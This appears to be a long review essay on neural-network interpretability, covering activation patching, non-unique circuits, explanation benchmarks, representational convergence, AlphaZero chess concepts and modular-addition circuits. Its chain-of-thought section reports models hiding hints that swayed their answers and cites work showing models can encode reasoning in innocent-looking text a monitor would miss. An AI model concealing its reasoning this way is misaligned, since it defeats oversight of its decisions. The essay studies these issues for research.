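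The scores themselves aren't false. In the second network, +1 is the correct difference from the baseline, and the mistake is to read it as advice about what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome, which doesn't follow. Even under their theorem, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and most methods give the right answer for linear models. Another option is to skip the scores and run the network on many altered inputs. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence of the relevant size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The theorem also doesn't cover sufficient reasons, which are guarantees about the output rather than scores.

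*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can succeed there.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test claims about what happens inside a network by changing its activations. The standard technique is *activation patching*, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs. The researcher runs the network on the original input, then on an altered input that lacks the relevant information, and then repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation copied from the other. The component was necessary if copying its altered value into the original run spoils the answer, and sufficient if copying its original value into the altered run restores the answer.

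The result of an intervention depends heavily on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to pick the right capital from two options, and selected 12 neurons with a strong effect. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons supplied a constant that the rest of the network relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals. A researcher who had only zeroed the neurons could easily have concluded that they store capitals.

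Yavuz also used questions that take two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying 12 activations from a run on the first step alone (which country?) into the run on the full question made the model rank the first step's answer above the correct one in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Copying activations of random neurons never did. This is much better evidence that the neurons carry relevant content. But activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so some of the effect was disruption.

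An activation test can thus show that a component matters when its activation is replaced in a particular way. Showing what the component represents requires a separate comparison designed for that purpose. An activation test is also easier to pass if it keeps connections that aren't part of the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the connections that belonged to the circuit.

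### Many explanations that pass

Even a strict test may not pick out one explanation. The exclusive-or function (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and asked which method it used. The network was small enough to check nearly everything.

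They first ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might carry out the intermediate steps. They tested the matches with an *interchange intervention*, which sets an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would have been for another input, does the same to the matching activations in the network, and checks that the outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

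These counts include many near-duplicates, because circuits that differ by one unnecessary unit count separately. But choosing the smallest circuit still didn't narrow them to one explanation. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

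Language models show similar redundancy. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the full group of 12 neurons was rarely needed to change the answer. Where the full group did change it, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

Such alternatives may reflect different mechanisms in the network or only variation in the search that found them. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated runs on words of the same frequency. But a circuit found with rare words worked about as well on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The differences were therefore by-products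 of the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two separate rules, which the tests distinguished.

Mahale also varied the method, and got a much worse result. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran the circuit search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement about the system's logic, of the kind that EU law requires in technical documentation. Fewer than half of the combinations yielded a circuit. Among those that did, 73% of pairs gave conflicting statements. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%)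 described a small one mostly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and on the same inputs they agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

Some of this disagreement is about size, which the settings partly determine. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the searches did find something. With one old model and one task, it is hard to say how general the problem is, but the two studies are compatible. A fixed method applied to different inputs found interchangeable circuits, whereas different methods found circuits that did different things, not all of which can be faithful to the whole network.

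### When two explanations are the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes counting two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. "A or B, but not both" and "the two inputs differ" always give the same output, but a network could compute the first using an intermediate value for "both" and the second without one, so this definition can treat them as different explanations.

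Their test doesn't require anyone to know the explanations. Given two networks, it makes variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, assuming this leaves the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if variants are equally similar to both networks, and near 0 if they are always more similar to the one they came from.

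Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the counting ones. On the sentence task with John and Mary, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 against one another, Pythia models scored 0.92, and pairs from different families scored 0.13. This matches earlier work that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Researchers could use this to study a small Pythia model in place of a larger one.

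The method has to start from a circuit to know which parts are safe to alter, so Mahale's problem recurs at that step. It also needs a limit on how activations may correspond to an algorithm's steps, because without one, as Sun and Toneva note, practically any algorithm fits any circuit.

### Is it a defect to have many?

Scientists normally have several explanations of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends *explanatory pluralism*, the view that different purposes call for different models of the same thing. On this view, we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches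 a single real structure. So an explanation of the lending network in terms of its arithmetic doesn't compete with one in terms of risk.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests choosing between valid explanations by qualities such as simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if one can't easily change its details and still account for the facts. An explanation that could equally well have named a different set of four neurons is easy to vary.

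But Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed, so pluralism doesn't fully answer them. If two circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, explanations that claim only sufficiency can both be true, and the network has a redundant circuit. The claim that the network computes XOR by one particular circuit is false, or at least misleading, because the behaviour may survive when that circuit is disabled. When two explanations predict different results for some intervention, an experiment can decide between them. When they predict the same results for every possible intervention, it's not clear that they disagree about anything.

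So having many true explanations is normal, but claiming that one is unique without testing for others is a mistake. The mistake matters a lot for uses that depend on uniqueness. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use any explanation that works. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit has to find every circuit that can produce it, and different auditors need to reach the same conclusion.

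### Predicting new outputs

A person who understands a network should be able to predict what it does next. Researchers call this *simulatability*, and it lets them compare very different kinds of explanation on one scale. The best-known attempt at a standard test for language models is *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), which uses yes/no questions on 12 topics related to safety, such as moral dilemmas and power-seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answer, because otherwise a textbook could help a reader predict a competent model's answers without any knowledge of the model itself. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions fill some of the blanks with phrases that haven't appeared before.

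Mills and colleagues tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict the answers of two small language models. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, then predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to the new question. They tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question that got a different answer, the model's own written justification, the words with the most attention, and the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. None reliably improved the predictions. On a scale where 0 is perfect, GPT-4's average error for one model was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other model, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

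GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, telling GPT-4 the formula's weights cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.16. Ten people each spent 40 hours on a sample of the questions. They too did no better overall with explanations than without them, though some explanations helped them on particular topics.

The models and methods in this test are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about explanations today. Later studies have also used explanations to improve a model's answers. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put written explanations into the prompts of four models. They found that choosing the explanations that scored highest on faithfulness gave small gains on average, and that different measures of faithfulness could lead to substantially different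 choices.

A prediction test can expose an empty explanation, since a faithful and complete one has to help a reader who can use it, but passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it's wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't describe how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly separates *utility*, whether an explanation helps users do what they want to do, from both faithfulness and plausibility.

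### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Language models can also generate explanations of their own answers. Many now write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. It is in ordinary language, and it's the only explanation most users see. Whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer has to be tested, because the training that produces this reasoning mostly rewards good answers.

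In the main experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, for example that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

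Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's opinion, a pattern in earlier answers, and information that the model seemed to have obtained improperly. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Across models, the hints acknowledged least often were those that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). The developer and the training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than the model's size did.

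A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A user who reads only the answer would therefore usually get a justification that omits the hint.

These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other experiments suggest the kind of hint matters even more. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even when a model mentions the hint, the rest of its reasoning could still be a confabulation.

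Defenders of written reasoning reply that these hints are the kind a model has least need to write about. "An expert favours C" can change the model's answer in one step inside the network. When a long calculation doesn't fit in the fixed number of layers the network has for each token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation. If a hint were a puzzle whose solution gave the answer, a model that used it would probably have to solve the puzzle in writing, where a reader could see it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, of the evaluation group METR, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in the strict sense. Young attributes a similar view to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish text that mirrors the computation exactly from text that only correlates with the behaviour a monitor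 is looking for.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing the text. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut off Claude models' reasoning partway or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The size of the effect varied widely from task to task. If the answer depends on the text, the text contributed to it; otherwise, the model reached its answer some other way.

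The reply is less reassuring for a model that has an incentive to hide something. Even if the model can't do a task without writing, people may not be able to follow the reasoning in what it writes. Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can encode steps of reasoning in text that appears to say something else.

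## Whether networks compute with concepts people can learn

A language model that hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text may still be using ordinary ideas, which a person could follow if someone decoded the text. A network might instead compute with ideas that nobody could follow, however they were worded. Even a short and faithful explanation would then be useless to a reader.

### Explanatory optimism

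Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a network uses it and people cannot translate it into terms they understand. They conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism restates this "no alien concepts" conjecture. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

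The principle requires the network to contain "implicit explanatory knowledge", internal structure that captures regularities in the world. This excludes a network that has only memorised random labels. The network must also belong to the same "explanatory complexity class" as people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model this idea on computers, since any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. If understanding works the same way, people can understand any intelligence in their own class, though they may need a lot of time, concise explanations, external memory and other tools.

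Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class or say how to measure "most". The comparison with computers shows little, because a person can simulate a computation without understanding it. The image classifier ResNet performs 10 billion operations on one photograph. At one operation a second, a person could work through them in about 320 years and arrive at the label "chair" without learning the reason for it. The principle therefore holds only if concise explanations exist, and the counting arguments rule those out for some networks.

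A network's concepts may be familiar, teachable or alien to a reader. "Debt above 2" in the lending network is familiar. A chess fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, is teachable to someone who has never heard of it. A reader could not learn an alien concept even with good teaching, notes and a computer. A successful lesson proves that a concept is teachable. But a lesson can also fail because the teaching was poor or the pupil badly prepared, so failure doesn't prove that the concept is alien. Experiments can therefore support explanatory optimism one concept at a time but can hardly refute it.

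### Natural abstractions

One reason to expect networks to learn few concepts alien to people is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it will burst its container needs only a few numbers, such as its pressure. Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. He also claims that people's concepts are typically these summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. A good summary is likely to be useful to a mind whatever its goals, because it bears on many things in many places.

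*Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that two minds' concepts can be translated into each other. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Once you know the bias, the first 500 flips don't help you predict the other 500. You can also estimate the bias to within about two percentage points from either half. The conditions are that knowing a quantity makes separate parts of the data independent in this way, and that you can recover the quantity from separate parts. A quantity that meets them is a *natural latent*. For example, someone who thinks of the coin in terms of odds can translate a statement about its percentage of heads into those terms.

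The guarantee applies only where natural latents exist, and the two minds must still work out which word refers to which quantity. The paper argues informally that networks will use natural latents, because a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel, or make predictions that don't depend on any single input, will tend to track these latents.

Readers of Wentworth's proposal objected that people, whose brains are nearly identical, already abstract in different ways. One described traditional Pacific navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators struggled to understand bird's-eye maps. Another reader expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction but "justice" to depend on human instincts and the accidents of evolution.

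Wentworth replied that minds need not share all their abstractions. For example, a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow have the same one. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. Under this claim, a network could still have natural abstractions that people lack, and some of these may be too large for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the pattern of DNA sequences that trees have in common, which people can refer to and reason about without knowing its contents. An explanation that mentioned such a pattern would be easy to read, but a reader would need a computer to make a prediction from it.

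In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticised the research programme's progress and methods. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and Wentworth largely agreed.

### Agreement between networks

If many kinds of minds learn the same abstractions, different networks should represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different architectures and one learns from images and the other from text.

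There are several ways to measure how similarly two networks represent the same things. To calculate *neighbour overlap* for 1,000 captioned photographs, researchers list, for each photograph, the ten others whose activations in an image network are most similar to its own. They do the same for the captions in a language model and count the items that appear on both lists. Chance alone gives an overlap of about 1%. Global measures such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compare the similarities between all pairs of photographs with those between all pairs of captions.

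Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores for the similarity between networks can rise simply because the networks are deeper or wider. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 50 layers each allow 2,500, so the best match is more likely to be high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. The apparent global convergence then largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, even between images and text, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

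However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the growth in global similarity when applied to the best match over layers. They consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong kind of agreement from evidence of only a weak kind, neighbour overlap.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, and trained models only 0.612. A high score between two trained models can therefore come from their shared architecture rather than from learning the same thing. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on problems too hard for them. They were less alike in the steps that lead to an answer, which an explanation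 of a decision has to describe.

Researchers still interpret this evidence very differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

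The finding that networks agree on which inputs are most similar seems fairly secure, but they can agree on this without sharing concepts. Two networks may both place a photograph of a spaniel next to one of a terrier, one because both animals are dogs and the other because both photographs show grass. Networks that agree with each other may also both differ from people.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that simple formulas could nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations. This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful enough for a very different learner to find them. It doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves, since information can be present in activations without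 affecting the output.

There is also a theoretical argument about language models. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that human concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic generate the text a model learns from. It then shows that the activations of a model trained to predict the next token are approximately weighted sums of the model's confidence in each concept's possible values, such as past or present tense. The assumption is reasonable for text that people wrote, but it presupposes much of what is in dispute. If other regularities in text also help prediction, training favors learning them for the same reason.

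### Regularities without names

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks may rely on bags of faulty heuristics instead of algorithms. Such a network could be accurate without having any concept worth naming. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of 10,000 independent cues, each right 51% of the time. It will be right about 98% of the time. A reader who studies any 100 of the cues can predict the right label only about 58% of the time, and deleting those 100 from the network barely changes its accuracy.

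"Most of the cues pointed to yes" is a true explanation of each decision, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why. Each cue may be understandable on its own, such as whether a certain pixel is slightly brighter than the one below it, but no small set of ideas can replace all 10,000. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspected something similar in the early layers of their image classifiers, where many inputs each had too little effect to appear in a rule.

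Real networks also respond to regularities that people don't notice or can't make sense of. Adding one meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a language model's response, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody has yet found a way to reason about why.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people readily worked out which sentence patterns a made-up verb could appear in, even when they attached no meaning to it. The language models' generalisations seemed to rely more on meaning. A model's concept of a verb may therefore differ somewhat from the one a reader would assume. This is evidence against the idea that models simply share our concepts, but people may still be able to learn theirs.

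### New words for a network's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose coining new words for the machines' concepts. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

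Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections to the proposal to coin new words. One is that bigger models will converge on human concepts anyway. They reply that this may have looked true while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap. Another is that existing words are enough, because we can always describe a concept at greater length. They concede that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time you want to mention one. By this account, a new word makes an explanation shorter and easier to combine with others. They acknowledge that it doesn't make an incomprehensible concept comprehensible, and that it succeeds only if the learner can grasp the concept.

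Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They added one new word to its vocabulary and left all its other weights unchanged. They then adjusted the numbers that represent the word until using it in a request produced answers with a chosen trait, such as flattery, brevity or error. Across seven simple traits, the new words moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

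They also asked the model what each new word meant. They tested the descriptions by putting them in place of the words and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the change in behaviour. But some would mislead a person. For example, the model described the word for deliberately wrong answers in terms of truncated sentences, missing words and "a digital shrug", though these descriptions produced more wrong answers than the word did.

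Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for a "lack" answer cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16, and the same request cut the median response of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models respond to "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning no English speaker would guess. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. An explanation in plain English can therefore pass a causal test on the model and still mean something else to its reader. These experiments tested only whether models respond to the words, not whether people can learn the concepts behind them.

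### Teaching grandmasters

The best experiment on whether people can learn a network's concepts is by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list of weights that gives each position a score. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, and for a given position the researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high as the others at every step. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid the concept, the preferred continuation had to score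 lower.

The researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one modestly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had presumably learned something there. They searched for concepts in two late layers, where activations from AlphaZero's own games varied in more independent directions than activations from human games. The difference was small. One layer had 8,269 such directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

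Most of the candidates did not survive the next two filters:

1. A concept had to be teachable to another network. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. After training on some of the examples, it had to improve on others. As a control, the pupil also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
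2. A concept had to be new. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 were left.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

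| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

They went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to just under half. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error must be too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

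Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, rather than the specific concepts. A control group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but the study used such a control only for the pupil network. But world champions already look for unobvious moves, so a hint to do so probably helped them less than it would help other players.

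For example, in a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and only then retreated it to the same square. This let AlphaZero give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

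Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. So the grandmaster apparently learned to apply a concept that nobody has fully put into words. This gives some support to explanatory optimism, since the concept was new and a person could learn it. But the grandmaster learned it from examples and still couldn't have given anyone a readable explanation of AlphaZero's move.

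The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a network could learn from a few examples, which probably favoured ones people could learn too. The rejected candidates weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, though, since many may have been familiar ideas or patterns that occur in only one position.

### Beyond chess

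Similar evidence comes from Go. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that human players had improved after superhuman programs appeared. The best-known surprise from such a program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote that nobody yet understood the general concept behind it. Players can thus benefit from a program's moves without knowing the reasons for them.

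Chess and Go are favourable cases for teaching people a network's concepts. A program far stronger than any person can mark the learners' answers, a few examples can illustrate a plan, and there are experts who have spent their lives on these games. Schut and colleagues chose champions for their study because they thought only people at the limits of human knowledge could grasp the concepts. For most of what a language model does, there is no such group of experts and often no agreed right answer.

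In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a suitable standard, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends for AI systems that do research. Michie called a learning program *ultra-strong* if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone. The grandmaster study doesn't quite meet this standard, because the players studied only examples and the study had no comparison group.

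As of late 2026, no one seems to have published such a test for a concept taken from a language model. People who have learned a model's concept should be better at predicting the model's responses, so the test wouldn't need questions with agreed right answers. One group could study examples chosen to illustrate the concept, while another studied the same number of the model's responses chosen at random. Both groups would then predict the model's responses to new prompts. If the first group did no better, the concept might be one that people can't learn, or the examples might have been poor.

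## Small networks explained completely

Nobody has fully put into words the concept the grandmasters learned to apply, but researchers have used familiar mathematics to describe nearly everything that a few very small networks do. The networks' tasks all have exactly known answers, so researchers can measure how much each description leaves out.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

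Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. They found that it treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
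2. It combines the two inputs' sines and cosines into those of the summed angle, following identities taught at school, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because 113 steps always bring the angle back to where it started.

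The number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. One frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a full turn and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

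### How they checked it

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights representing the input numbers contain only six sizable frequencies, and that later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the hidden units to the output are within 0.55% of a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

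When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network did much worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in a single frequency, and the accuracy didn't change. When they blocked only the ten patterns, the network did worse than if it had guessed.

Using the formula in place of the network's own scores also cut the error on new pairs to about a fifth of what it had been. So the explanation describes the algorithm but not the network's small departures from it. This omission hardly matters for a network that is almost always right.

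The explanation also let researchers follow the circuit's development during training, which the outputs did not show. The network memorised its training pairs within 1,400 passes through the data, but it got few other pairs right until about pass 10,000, when its performance suddenly jumped. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies, and found that the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump came afterwards, when a training rule that shrinks weights removed the memorised answers. According to Barez and colleagues, a later theory of the competition between the memorised and general solutions correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking".

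### What the first account left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. But step 2 requires multiplying two activations together, which no single hidden unit can do. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that nobody had explained how hidden units produce these products.

They studied a simplified version of the network that adds modulo 59, and found that its hidden layer does numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each hidden unit has its own angle φ and supplies one rectangle. The area they estimate is

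∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle and k now includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, up to a constant. In the network they examined most closely, the sum of the rectangles was within 3 to 5% of the true area.

Unlike the network above, theirs averages the two inputs' points on the circle, a method that Zhong and colleagues had named the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Averaging multiplies every score by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the signal almost vanishes when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. Yet the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's scores and the pizza formula for only 86%, so comparing the outputs alone with the two formulas would have identified the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues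 traced the clock formula's better fit to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which compensate where the main signal fades.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, Zhong and colleagues found procedures called the "clock" and the "pizza", along with a variety of more complex ones.

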